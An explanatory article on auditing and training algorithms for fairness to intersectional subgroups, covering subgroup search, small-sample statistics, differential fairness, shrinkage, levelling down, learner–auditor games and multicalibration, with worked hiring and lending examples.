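| Employment | 378,817 | 11 | 18,381,599 |
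| Public health coverage | 138,554 | 12 | 56,008,799 |

On samples of 50,000 people, ten minutes was enough to find the worst conjunction in every dataset, but five minutes sometimes was not. For linear subgroups, the solver could not always finish within 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours), but the subgroups it had found by then were consistently more unfair than those GerryFair found. On the full employment dataset, it took about 1.3 hours to find a more unfair subgroup than GerryFair had. An auditor relying on GerryFair could therefore miss a worse subgroup and declare the system fair.

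Conjunctions are also easier to act on. In the travel-time data, the worst conjunction was white women, while the worst linear subgroup found was defined by a weighted sum of 18 terms, which makes it hard to tell who belongs to it.

Even a completed search does not quite prove fairness. Hsu and colleagues object that commercial solvers get some of their speed from rounding and from shortcuts that can go wrong, so a finding of no violation may be mistaken. Auditors also have to divide age and income into bands before searching, and their choice of bands can change which subgroup looks worst. A malicious user could use the same search to find a disadvantaged subgroup to target.

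No method can search attributes that are missing from the auditor's data. Even an exhaustive search would miss the advertiser who excluded people with AIDS if the data included HIV status but not AIDS diagnoses.

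## How can fairness be measured for a very small subgroup?

After a search singles out a subgroup, the auditor must still judge whether its low selection rate could be due to chance. In the pool of 1,000 applicants, the software selected 10 of 50 Black women. An employer with 200 applicants in the same proportions would have 10 Black women and might select 2. Both rates are 20%, but the smaller sample is much weaker evidence that the low rate isn't due to chance.

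| | 10 of 50 selected | 2 of 10 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| 95% confidence interval | 11% to 33% | 6% to 51% |
| Chance of a result this low if the true rate is 50% | about 1 in 84,000 | about 1 in 18 |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The smaller employer's data are consistent with almost total exclusion of Black women and, just barely, with equal treatment.

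The four-fifths rule does not account for this uncertainty. Suppose the software gives everyone, including the ten Black women, a 50% chance of being selected. It will still select three or fewer of them 17% of the time, which puts their impact ratio below 0.8. With 50 Black women, a ratio that low occurs only 6% of the time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* criticises audits that compare a single estimate with an arbitrary threshold, and proposes hypothesis tests that adapt to the size of the group.

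Auditors can also miss a real disparity. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a gap of a given size. Suppose an auditor wants 80% power to detect a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%, which is an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 384.

A slightly more exact formula gives 388. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people. With 50 Black women and 950 other applicants, an auditor has a 28% chance of detecting the ten-point gap. The chance reaches 80% when the gap is about 20 points.

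Few subgroups are that large once an auditor combines several attributes. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 subgroups for a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. Even if all the subgroups were the same size, the dataset would need about a million people to have 390 in each. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) divide a widely used American census dataset into groups. The smallest group has 9,216 people when they divide by gender, 963 when they add nationality (American or not), and five when they also add race.

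### Testing many subgroups

At the 5% significance level, a test of a fairly treated subgroup gives a false alarm one time in 20. An auditor who tests 20 separate subgroups, all fairly treated, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. With 1,000 such subgroups, the auditor should expect about 50 false alarms.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This makes real disparities harder to detect. To detect the gap between 50% and 40%, the auditor needs about 740 people per group with 20 tests and nearly 1,200 with 1,000 tests. A correction for multiple tests removed 54 positions from Bommasani and colleagues' count of adverse impact. Some of these were probably false alarms, but others may have been real disparities.

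Small groups are a bigger obstacle than the number of groups. Kim and colleagues prove a limit on the error in estimating the worst disparity. Ignoring smaller terms, it grows with the square root of

log(number of groups) / size of the smallest group.

Going from 1,000 groups to a million therefore costs about as much precision as halving the smallest group.

A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups an auditor flags. The auditor ranks the subgroups by p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real disparity. To keep the expected share of false alarms at or below 10%, the auditor finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 10% × k / (number of tests), and flags the first k subgroups. With 20 tests, the limit for the fifth-smallest p-value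 is 2.5%, so a value of 2% is enough to flag the first five subgroups. A Bonferroni correction that holds the chance of any false alarm to 5% would require a p-value of at most 0.25% for each subgroup.

An auditor may also want to ignore trivial gaps. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether each disparity exceeds a tolerance and corrects for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. One of its simulations divides 1,000 people among 26 groups, about 38 in each, with a tolerance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1. Even without the correction, a group of that size needs a measured disparity of about 0.52, twice the tolerance, to be flagged at the 5% level.

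In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) offer guarantees for overlapping subgroups, such as women, Black people and Black women. Their method uses the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples with replacement from the audit data. For each new sample, the auditor recalculates every subgroup's disparity, scales its deviation from the original estimate by group size, and records the largest scaled deviation. The 95th percentile of these recorded values gives a margin of error for every subgroup. In large samples, all the resulting bounds have a 95% chance of holding at once.

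An auditor can use the bounds to certify that a system treats certain subgroups acceptably. To flag mistreated subgroups, Cherian and Candès use a weaker guarantee, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. They applied this method to COMPAS risk scores for 6,781 defendants, testing 58 subgroups defined by race, gender and age. They sought to flag subgroups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average, with at most 10% of flags expected to be false.

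The guarantees are weakest for the smallest subgroups. Without the scaling, the bounds were useless for all but the largest groups. With it, the margin of error grows at the usual rate as groups shrink to a chosen minimum size, such as 1% of the data. Below that size, the margin quadruples each time the group's size halves. An auditor can include a group of ten people, but will rarely be able to certify anything about it.

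### Differential fairness

Kearns and colleagues weight the disparity a subgroup faces by the subgroup's size, which can hide severe mistreatment of a small group. Himmelreich and colleagues add that this weighting discourages data collection. Suppose a model is right for 15% of a subgroup and 85% of people overall. Multiplying the gap of 0.70 by the subgroup's share of the data gives a score of 0.007 if the subgroup makes up 1% of the data and 0.14 if it makes up 20%. A company that gathered more data on the subgroup could therefore fail an audit it had passed, without changing how it treats anyone.

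*Differential fairness*, from *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, leaves out the weighting. It requires that, for every outcome y and every pair of intersectional subgroups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome y | subgroup i) / P(outcome y | subgroup j) ≤ e^ε.

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the logarithm of the largest ratio, and it is zero when all subgroups have the same chances. For the 1,000 applicants, the largest ratio is between the selection rates of Black men (60%) and Black women (20%), so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. If subgroups were defined by race alone or sex alone, ε would be zero. An impact ratio of 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, corresponds to an ε of about 0.22.

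Differential fairness is stricter than the four-fifths rule because it also covers unfavourable outcomes. The federal agencies' arrest-record example passes the four-fifths rule, but its rejection rates of 10% and 4% have a ratio of 2.5, so ε is 0.92.

The value of ε also limits what an outsider can learn from a decision. Black men outnumber Black women three to one among the 1,000 applicants and nine to one among those selected. Someone who knows only that a Black applicant was selected can therefore triple the odds that the person is a man, and this factor of three equals e^ε.

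Without the weighting, small samples make the measure unstable. At the larger employer, selecting one more or one fewer Black woman would change ε from 1.10 to 1.00 or 1.20. At the smaller employer, the same change would move ε to 0.69 or 1.79. If the smaller employer selected none of the ten Black women, ε would be infinite.

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* suggests adding a small number, α, to the count of each outcome in each subgroup. With α = 1, two selected out of ten becomes 3/12, or 25%, and none out of ten becomes 1/12, or 8%. But a subgroup with no one in it gets a selection rate of 1/2, which doesn't stand out as an error. Molina and Loiseau point out that the most disadvantaged subgroup may be missing from the data. When an auditor divides a small dataset by many attributes, α almost entirely determines the result, an objection that *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer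 Optimization* repeats.

### Borrowing data from other groups

An auditor can get a steadier estimate for a small subgroup by using data on related groups. For example, how a system treats women and how it treats Black people may indicate how it treats Black women. Structured regression does this by estimating effects for race, sex and, where there is enough data, their combinations.

Foulds and colleagues propose a hierarchical Bayesian model that fits a regression on race and sex, then lets each subgroup's rate differ from the prediction as far as the subgroup's own data justify. They estimated ε from 1% of the census data and compared it with a consensus estimate from the full dataset. The average error was 2.1 with raw counts, 0.74 after adding α, and 0.34 with the hierarchical model. On 1% of the COMPAS data, the hierarchical model reduced the error by less, from 0.54 with raw counts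 to 0.39, and a simpler Bayesian regression had an even lower error of 0.21.

*Empirical-Bayes shrinkage* works similarly but pulls each estimate towards an overall average. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, a measure of whether a model's explanations are equally stable across subgroups, use this formula:

new estimate = w × subgroup's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = n / (n + λ).

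Here n is the size of the subgroup and λ sets the strength of the pull. The same formula also works for selection rates. With λ = 50, the estimate for 50 Black women moves from 20% to 35%, and the estimate for ten moves from 20% to 45%. At the smaller employer, the estimate for the 30 Black men falls from 60% to 53.75%. Black women's impact ratio is then 45/53.75, or 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule even though the software selected only two of the ten.

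Shrinkage makes the estimate more accurate unless the subgroup is too unusual. If the software's true selection rate for the ten women is 50%, shrinkage reduces the typical error of the estimate from 16 percentage points to 3. If the true rate is 20%, it raises the error from 13 points to 25. Shrinkage therefore reduces error on average across many subgroups but increases it for the few that auditors most need to find.

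The hierarchical model has a similar weakness when race and sex interact. In the pool of 1,000, it would pull the estimate for Black women towards the regression's misleading 50%. If the disadvantages of race and sex added up without interacting, the pull would improve the estimate.

### Estimates from marginal groups

Molina and Loiseau approximate intersectional unfairness by adding up the unfairness for each attribute. They tested this on 12 sets of eight protected attributes in an American census dataset of nearly 2.5 million people, and the approximation was reasonably close to the true value on average. In the pool of 1,000, where both marginal figures are zero, the approximation is zero but the true value is 1.10. They suggest merging attributes into combined ones wherever there is enough data. Merging race and sex would give the right answer for this pool, but that requires enough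 data on Black women.

They also prove upper bounds based on the marginal figures and a measure of how strongly the attributes depend on one another. These bounds allow exceptions. If an auditor picks one of the software's decisions at random, then two random people who received that outcome, the bound must hold for their subgroups with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

For the 1,000 applicants, one of these bounds on ε is about 5.5 when δ = 0.1, which would allow one subgroup to be nearly 250 times as likely as another to receive some outcome. Molina and Loiseau call their bounds "not very effective" and value them mainly for explaining how marginal and intersectional fairness are related.

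Allowing exceptions also changes what an auditor is measuring. In the pool of 1,000, 9.3% of the random pairs consist of a Black woman and someone from another subgroup. With δ = 0.1, the auditor can ignore all of these pairs, and the exact value falls from 1.10 to 0.30. Himmelreich and colleagues object that such a measure permits severe discrimination if it affects few enough people.

### Missing and self-reported data

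All of these methods assume that the auditor knows who belongs to each subgroup. Applicants often decline to state their race, as about 60% did in the Pymetrics records. If they decline at random, the sample is just smaller. But suppose the software selects 10 of 50 Black women, a rate of 20%. If 8 of the 10 selected report their race and sex, and only 12 of the 40 rejected do, the auditor sees 8 selected out of 20, or 40%. A confidence interval does not account for this error, and a larger sample with the same reporting pattern would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

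Wrong labels can also hide a disparity, especially in a small subgroup. If the employer's records list 20 of the 400 white women as Black, and the software selected 11 of those 20, the rate for Black women appears to be 21 out of 70, or 30%. Inferring race from names or addresses can cause such errors. Self-reports avoid that guessing, but people can interpret the same category differently or change their answers between forms.

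The categories can also be too crude. In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that common datasets, including ones they use, reduce race and gender to two values each. This leaves no category for non-binary people or people of mixed heritage. An auditor may also drop small categories, as New York City allows in audits of hiring software. The remaining figures then provide no evidence about the people left out.

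### Levelling down

Even with perfect data, differential fairness can prefer a system that is worse for everyone. Maheshwari and colleagues compare two models by their true positive rates for the worst-off and best-off subgroups:

| | Worst-off subgroup | Best-off subgroup | ε for these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 0.18 |
| Model B | 65% | 95% | 0.38 |

Capable people in both subgroups have a better chance under Model B, but Model A scores as fairer on differential fairness. Only Model A would meet the four-fifths standard at these rates.

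In the pool of 1,000, an employer could reduce ε to zero by selecting 20% of every subgroup. It would then select 200 people instead of 500, but the same number of Black women. This objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed, because every place taken from one group goes to another. It is stronger for loans or medical tests, where a decision-maker can refuse more people without accepting anyone else.

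Levelling down is harder to notice with intersectional subgroups. The best-off and worst-off subgroups usually make up a small share of the population, so a model can get worse for both with little effect on its overall accuracy.

Maheshwari and colleagues found cases of this when they tested four fairness methods. One task was to detect smiles in photographs of faces, with subgroups defined by sex, youth, attractiveness and pale skin. One method, FairGrad, raised the false positive rate from 8% to 14% for the best-off subgroup and from 36% to 39% for the worst-off. Yet ε improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34, a change well within the variation between runs. Another method, adversarial training, lowered both error rates and ε, so a better score does not always mean levelling down.

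*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that developers level down because doing so is mathematically convenient, not because law or ethics requires it. It concedes that improving a system for the worst-off group can take more time and new data, and is not always possible.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a replacement that combines the worst-off subgroup's performance with the gap between subgroups:

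unfairness = a × (1 − worst performance) + (1 − a) × relative gap.

Performance ranges from 0 to 1, and a sets the weight on the worst-off subgroup. The recommended value of a is 0.5 by default, and 0.75 where mistakes harm some groups more than others or where data on disadvantaged groups are unreliable.

The published formula for the relative gap appears to be the wrong way round. It is

(1 − best performance) / (1 − worst performance),

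which equals 1, its highest value, when the two subgroups do equally well, and falls as the best-off subgroup pulls ahead. The experimental results match this formula. The discussion of Models A and B, however, puts the point at which the ranking changes at a = 0.81, which is correct only if the relative gap is 1 minus this ratio. With that correction, the measure still prefers Model A at both 0.5 and 0.75. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to fairness, and the corrected measure does not solve the problem in its own example at the recommended settings. The evidence of levelling down is unaffected, because it comes from the error rates for each subgroup.

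Himmelreich and colleagues ask whether a system performs well enough for each subgroup, rather than comparing subgroups with each other. Under this standard, making the best-off subgroup worse off cannot improve the result. But when a subgroup is small, there is still the question of who has the burden of proving whether the system meets the standard.

Suppose a model must be right at least 70% of the time for every subgroup, and it is right for six of the ten people in one subgroup. The 90% confidence interval for its accuracy there runs from about 35% to 85%. Because 70% is inside the interval, an auditor who presumes the model fair until the data show otherwise would pass it. An auditor who requires proof of fairness would fail it, and would also fail a model that was right for eight of the ten. At 80% accuracy, the second auditor would need data on about 45 people to prove that the model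 meets the standard.

Presuming that a system is fair unless the data show otherwise can reward a company for collecting too little data to reveal a problem. But when Himmelreich and colleagues simulated data collection on standard datasets, fairness scores under this presumption tended to rise with more data, as did the models' accuracy. They suggest that requiring proof of fairness may be more appropriate where the ethical risks are high.

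## Can a system be trained to be fair to many subgroups at once?

Developers can train a system to treat many overlapping subgroups alike, as long as each one is large enough to measure. Some methods make selection rates or error rates more equal, which usually reduces accuracy. Others adjust predicted probabilities until they are accurate within every subgroup. This reduces accuracy only slightly but can leave selection rates far apart.

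### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues built a training method around their audit that alternates between two programs. The *learner* trains a classifier to make as few errors as possible. The *auditor* then looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, measured as in the audit by the gap in false positive rates weighted by subgroup size. If the violation exceeds the tolerance γ, the learner trains a new classifier with a penalty for violations, and the auditor searches again.

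With the penalty, the learner minimises

error rate + C × (violation − γ),

where C sets how much a violation costs. Suppose C is 10 and the penalised subgroup contains 10% of the people who are truly negative cases. If its false positive rate is too high, each further false positive there costs as much as 1 + 10 × (1 − 0.1) = 10 ordinary errors.

A classifier trained only against the latest penalty would tend to overcorrect. The learner therefore responds to the average of all the penalties so far, and the auditor examines an equal mixture of all the classifiers so far. The final rule is this mixture, which picks one of the classifiers at random for each person and uses its decision.

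If one classifier selects 20% of Black women and another selects 80%, an employer who chooses between them by coin toss for each applicant will select half of Black women on average. But two applicants with identical records can get different decisions. If the employer instead tossed the coin once and used the same classifier for everyone, it would select either 20% or 80% of Black women.

Kearns and colleagues analyze a version of the game that adds random noise to the learner's choices. They prove that, with high probability, the mixture's error is within a small margin ν of the lowest error any mixture could achieve under the fairness limits, and no subgroup's violation exceeds γ by more than a small multiple of ν. The number of rounds grows as 1/ν⁴, so halving the margin requires 16 times as many rounds.

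The proof assumes that both programs solve their problems perfectly, but in the worst case auditing is computationally hard, and so is the learner's problem for linear classifiers. The classifiers and subgroups must also be simple enough, and there must be enough data, for rates in the data to match rates among new people.

In their experiments, the team replaced the perfect programs with linear regressions and used a simpler version of the game without the noise, which is known only to converge eventually. They also set C to 10. At that value, the bound allows violations to exceed γ by 0.1, nearly four times the largest violation they found in an unconstrained model on their main dataset. The theory therefore provides almost no guarantee for these experiments, and the method's performance in them has to be judged from the measured results.

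### Does marginal training leave subgroups behind?

In their follow-up study, Kearns and colleagues compared the game with a method that equalises false positive rates only for marginal groups. They trained linear classifiers on four datasets and audited each classifier for unfairness to linear subgroups.

| Dataset and prediction | Records | Protected attributes | Subgroup fairness after marginal training |
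|---|---|---|---|
| Communities: high violent crime | 1,994 | 18 | Much worse than with the game |
| Adult: income of $50,000 or more | 2,021 | 3 | Considerably worse |
| Student: course performance | 396 | 5 | Worse, with no steady relation to marginal fairness |
| Law School: passing the bar exam | 2,053 | 4 | Almost as good |

On three of the four datasets, a classifier trained for marginal fairness remained less fair to subgroups than one trained with the game. Marginal training usually reduced subgroup unfairness too, but by less. The number of attributes does not explain the exception, because Adult has fewer attributes than Law School and still showed a large gap.

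The size of the problem varied by dataset. Multiplying a violation by the number of records gives the number of excess false positives in the worst subgroup. On the Student data, marginal training reduced the violation to 0.002 at best and the game reduced it to zero, a difference of less than one of the 396 students. On the Communities data, the unconstrained model had a violation of 0.026, or about 52 communities.

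The game reduced those 52 excess false positives to fewer than 10 while raising the error rate from 12% to 16%. It therefore misclassified about 80 more communities to remove some 42 excess false positives. In the original experiment on the same data, removing the violation entirely raised the error rate to about 21%, compared with 30% for a rule that labels every community low-crime. On the Student data, removing it entirely raised the error rate by only 2 percentage points.

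The four-dataset comparison is better evidence that the problem arises in ordinary training than the first experiment by Kearns and colleagues. They found a subgroup with a false positive rate 0.26 above the overall rate, which seems more dramatic, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They call the gap a 61% increase, which implies an overall false positive rate of about 43%. Since 70% of the communities are actually low-crime, false positives alone would produce an error rate of about 30%, no better than labelling every community low-crime. Yet they describe the classifier's error as not far above the best achievable.

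The team trained and tested on the same records, so that comparison does not show whether the fairness would carry over to new people. On the Adult data, the game had not converged after about 180,000 rounds. Because the regression auditor can miss violations, the trained models could look fairer than they are.

To check this last point, Kearns and colleagues reran the game on the Communities data with two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents, and used a second program to measure the violation in each of 400 subgroups. In the first round, 61% of the subgroups had violations above 0.02. After about 1,300 rounds, no violation exceeded 0.0028. The regression auditor worked in this case, though two attributes are a much easier test than 18.

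### Newer penalties

Later methods keep the idea of a fairness penalty but drop the random mixture of classifiers. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* is the closest of these to the game. A solver finds an accurate classifier, searches for the subgroup it treats worst, adds a rule protecting that subgroup, and solves the problem again. It often needs fewer than ten such rules, and it produces a single classifier that people can read.

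Lee and colleagues use a penalty based on *distance covariance*. For each pair of people, the method compares how far apart their predictions are with how far apart their protected attributes are. In theory, the measure is zero only when the predictions are independent of the attributes. The software that selected half of every marginal group in the pool of 1,000 applicants would incur a penalty if race and sex were entered as one combined attribute, but not if they were entered separately. The method can also use age as a number, without dividing it into bands, but doubling the number of people roughly quadruples the computation.

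The first of the two versions tested combines the attributes as just described. The second, joint distance covariance, also counts the links among the protected attributes, which training cannot remove. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, where age and ethnicity are related, the second version became erratic when the penalty was large.

The *doubly regressing* method of Kim and colleagues starts with a list of every marginal group, every combination of two attributes, and every full subgroup above a minimum size. A second model is trained to predict which groups a person belongs to from the main model's prediction for that person, and it simultaneously searches for the combination of groups that is easiest to predict. The penalty on the main model grows with the second model's accuracy. The method needs only one second model, however long the list is.

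| Method and data | Protected attributes | Result on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covariance, COMPAS | 3 | Share of variation in predictions due to subgroup averages fell from 25% to 9–10%; accuracy fell from 66.3% to 63.2% (combined) or 64.6% (joint) |
| Distance covariance, 100,000 motor insurance policies | 2 | The same share fell from 8.1% to 0.6%; prediction error rose by 0.8% (combined) or 1.6% (joint) |
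| Doubly regressing, Adult and Dutch census data | 4 and 2 | About as good as the game and a simple marginal penalty |
| Doubly regressing, online comments | 3 | Better subgroup fairness than the marginal penalty |
| Doubly regressing, Communities | 18 | Better than the marginal penalty on both kinds of fairness, and better than the game on marginal fairness |

The two methods have not been compared on the same data, so the table doesn't show which is better. Doubly regressing also protects fewer subgroups than the figure of 18 attributes suggests. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes define 262,144 subgroups, but only 1,180 occur in the Communities data, and only five of those contain more than 1% of the communities. Kim and colleagues set the minimum subgroup size at 1%, so the method protects those five, plus the marginal groups and the pairs. They found that lowering the minimum did not guarantee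 fairness for small subgroups, and they advise against trying to cover them all.

Small sample sizes also limited the distance covariance method. Some disparities persisted among very young and very old defendants, and the training data included only five men over 65 in the ethnic category "Other". Statistical tests still showed that the COMPAS predictions depended on the protected attributes. Lee and colleagues expected this because they had chosen a mild penalty to preserve accuracy.

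### Multicalibration

All of these methods work on rates or on the spread of predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead require predicted probabilities to be accurate within each subgroup. A predictor is *multicalibrated* for a collection of groups if, for every group S in the collection and every predicted value v,

|v − average true probability among members of S with prediction v| ≤ α,

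where α is a tolerance. The formal definition allows exceptions for small sets of people. The groups may overlap, and they need not involve protected attributes at all. Related work makes similar demands of accuracy, or of how differently a system treats similar people, a criterion called metric multifairness.

The lender from the second section gave all 1,000 people a 50% chance of repaying. This score was calibrated for each marginal group but not for the subgroups. In this example, the collection consists of the four marginal groups and the four subgroups, and α is 0.05.

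| | People | Actually repay | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 53.75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White women | 400 | 46.25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Black men | 150 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Black women | 50 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The largest gap is 0.3, for Black women, so the first update moves their score to 0.8. Half of the Black people who started with a score of 0.5 repay, but those who remain at 0.5 after this update are all men, and only 40% of them repay, so the second update moves their score to 0.4. The scores for white men and white women are each off by 0.0375, which is within the tolerance, so the procedure stops.

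It has to stop eventually because each update makes the predictions more accurate. Moving a set of people to their true repayment rate reduces the total squared error by

number of people moved × gap².

The first update reduces the total by 50 × 0.3² = 4.5 and the second by 150 × 0.1² = 1.5, taking it from 250 to 244. If every update moves at least 50 people by more than 0.05, each one reduces the total by at least 50 × 0.05² = 0.125. The total starts at 250 and cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most 2,000 updates.

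The same argument explains why multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. It does make the model more complicated, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out. To score new applicants, the lender has to keep the updates and apply them in order, a step missing from the original pseudocode, according to *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024). In general, finding the next group to correct is as hard as auditing. A real lender also sees only a sample of outcomes, so some updates will correct for chance patterns in that sample.

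### What accurate scores leave open

Multicalibration prevents one kind of discrimination, in which a lender gives everyone in a poor community the same low score even though some rule in the collection identifies the members who would repay.

Multicalibration doesn't equalise selection rates. If the lender requires a score of at least 0.6, the corrected scores lead it to approve every Black woman and nobody else. Scores that matched everyone's true chances would be multicalibrated for every possible collection of groups, and they would still produce different selection rates for groups whose chances differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this, and compare it to a forecaster who correctly predicts that it will rain on 80% of days in one city and 20% in another. The first city's mayor might complain that its sunny days got gloomier forecasts than the other city's, but nobody could have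 told in advance which days would be sunny.

Multicalibration also does not stop a vendor from choosing whom to serve, because it constrains the scores, not the decisions. A vendor with accurate scores can ignore them for Black women, or advertise to only half of the people who qualify. Accurate scores even make it easier for a vendor to deliberately damage a group's record by selecting its weakest members.

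A lender who wants fair decisions therefore needs another step. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that, for several fairness constraints, the best rule applies a threshold to the score, and the threshold depends on one adjustable number for each protected group. This holds even when groups overlap. To protect Black women, the lender has to include them as a separate group.

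### When the extra step helps

The 1,000 borrowers were an easy case because the original score ignored all the differences among them. Real models have usually learned many of those differences already. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues tested how much multicalibration adds. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. For each dataset, they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or people over 40 with a college education, and measured the largest calibration error in any group.

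On tabular data, which most lenders and employers use, the extra step did not improve on ordinary training for simple neural networks. It helped more with badly calibrated models and with large image and language models. Older corrections that ignore groups sometimes did nearly as well. One of these, isotonic regression, replaces scores with observed frequencies while keeping people in the same order.

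Part of the reason is that multicalibration needs its own data. In the comparison, Hansen and colleagues used all the available data except a validation set for ordinary training, but the multicalibration runs had to reserve some of it for the correction. The multicalibration algorithms were also sensitive to their settings and could overfit. For the original algorithm, the number of people needed typically grows as 1/α⁴, where α is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance requires data on about 16 times as many people.

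Theory also suggests that ordinary training should do well, because a flexible enough model should already have learned any simple correction for a group that would lower its overall error. Hansen and colleagues note that the proofs rely on idealised training. Their own finding covers short lists of groups, so it is not evidence that ordinary models are calibrated for millions of intersections.

Work from 2025 and 2026 qualifies these findings. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports that the choice of older correction matters a great deal. In its test on American census data, isotonic regression lowered one model's multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, but Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, raised it to 0.41. Multicalibration does not always help image models either. On photographs of celebrities, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*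 (2026) reports a worst calibration error of 3.4 percentage points both before and after a multicalibration step. That model was already fairly well calibrated, which fits the earlier pattern.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) are among the researchers who have tried to repair the algorithms. In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, they trace part of the problem to rounding. The standard methods sort predictions into bins in every iteration and correct each bin separately, so corrections are unreliable for bins with few people, and the damage from badly chosen bins may grow over the iterations. They analyse an alternative in which each iteration trains a new model that receives the previous model's prediction as an extra input, and rounding happens only once, at the end.

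This approach provably produces multicalibrated predictions if the models are expressive enough, but more expressive models need more data, so avoiding rounding has its own drawback. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also avoids repeated rounding, by adding many small decision trees to an existing model. Because of the earlier results on tabular data, its experiments include photographs of faces and skin lesions as well as census records. It is still sensible for a lender with ordinary tabular data to measure calibration for each subgroup first and correct it only if there is a gap.

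### Costs to other groups

The studies of the game and the newer penalties mostly report overall accuracy, so they don't show which groups the extra errors affect. Some of these errors follow from arithmetic. In the COMPAS data, young African-American men have the highest recorded reoffending rates. If a penalty moves every subgroup's average prediction towards the same level and the overall average stays the same, predictions for older defendants and for women have to rise above their recorded rates. In the insurance data, men make more claims than women in every region, so equal predictions would make women pay for part of men's claims.

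The group that is wrongly labelled more often can also change during training. In the test with 400 subgroups, Kearns and colleagues found that the first classifier wrongly labelled mostly white communities as violent more often than mostly Black ones. By the seventh round the pattern had reversed, and by the thirteenth it had reversed again. The swings then shrank, but a developer who stopped early could have ended up with a classifier that treated either group worse.

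Protecting subgroups may not protect marginal groups, which are defined by a single attribute such as sex or race, if the fairness measure holds small groups to a looser standard. When Kim and colleagues removed the marginal groups from the list, the model could satisfy their subgroup measure and still become less fair when judged by sex or race alone.

Multicalibration makes predictions more accurate overall but can still leave a group worse off. If the lender in the example approves everyone with a score of at least 0.45, all 1,000 people get loans before the correction. Afterwards, the lender refuses the 150 Black men, 60 of whom would have repaid.

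## Which subgroups should count?

An auditor checks Black women separately because parity for women overall can hide how a system treats Black women. But an average for Black women can also hide how the system treats older Black women, or older Black women with a disability. Philosophers call this a *regress*, because whatever justifies one split seems to justify the next, until every group contains one person.

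*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes surveys with six options for religion, seven for race and 20 for country of origin. Those three attributes alone produce 840 combinations, nearly one for each person in the pool of 1,000 applicants.

A rule that required parity for every set of applicants would be useless. Each applicant is a set of one, so the employer would have to select everyone, select no one, or hold a lottery with equal odds. Comparing error rates has the same problem. If 500 of the applicants could do the job and the software rejects 25 of them, its true positive rate is 95% overall but 0% for those 25 people. That gap shows only that the software makes mistakes.

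An employer can also use the regress against the people it has mistreated. In *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, Gasdaglis and Madva imagine twelve Asian American women who allege race-based sexual harassment. The women differ in class, sexual orientation and the countries their families come from. If every such difference changes the nature of the discrimination, the employer can argue that no two of them suffered the same kind, so they have no claim as a group. The regress continues past the individual, since one woman may face different treatment when she is young or old, employed or unemployed.

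*Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) presents a dilemma for defining intersectional fairness as parity between subgroups. Splitting groups repeatedly eventually leaves only individuals, and parity between individuals has no particular connection to racism or sexism. Stopping earlier means including some groups and leaving out others, which is the same objection that proponents of this definition raise against testing for race and sex alone.

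Kong describes a company that trains hiring software on 25 years of applications. Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees have mostly done well at the company, while few Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees have. The software therefore learns to prefer the visa holders. The company has to decide whether the West Coast graduates are a mistreated subgroup or whether their record is a coincidence.

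### Where could the splitting stop?

One option is to stop at combinations of the characteristics that discrimination law covers. This rules out the choice of university but still leaves many subgroups. Gasdaglis and Madva list eight characteristics under US federal law: age, disability, genetic information, national origin, pregnancy, race, religion and sex. With only two values each, these would form 256 subgroups. The list also changes over time. Kong points out that legal protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is relatively new, and a company that followed the older list would have ignored both.

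Legal status also doesn't explain why a combination matters. Gasdaglis and Madva describe an employer that hires Muslims and hires people over 40, but hires no Muslims over 40. They expect readers to be less sure that this is discrimination than they would be in a case about Black women. Then they add a memo in which the chief executive says that older Muslims, unlike younger Muslims or older Christians, won't fit in. The case now looks like plain discrimination, although the law on age and religion hasn't changed.

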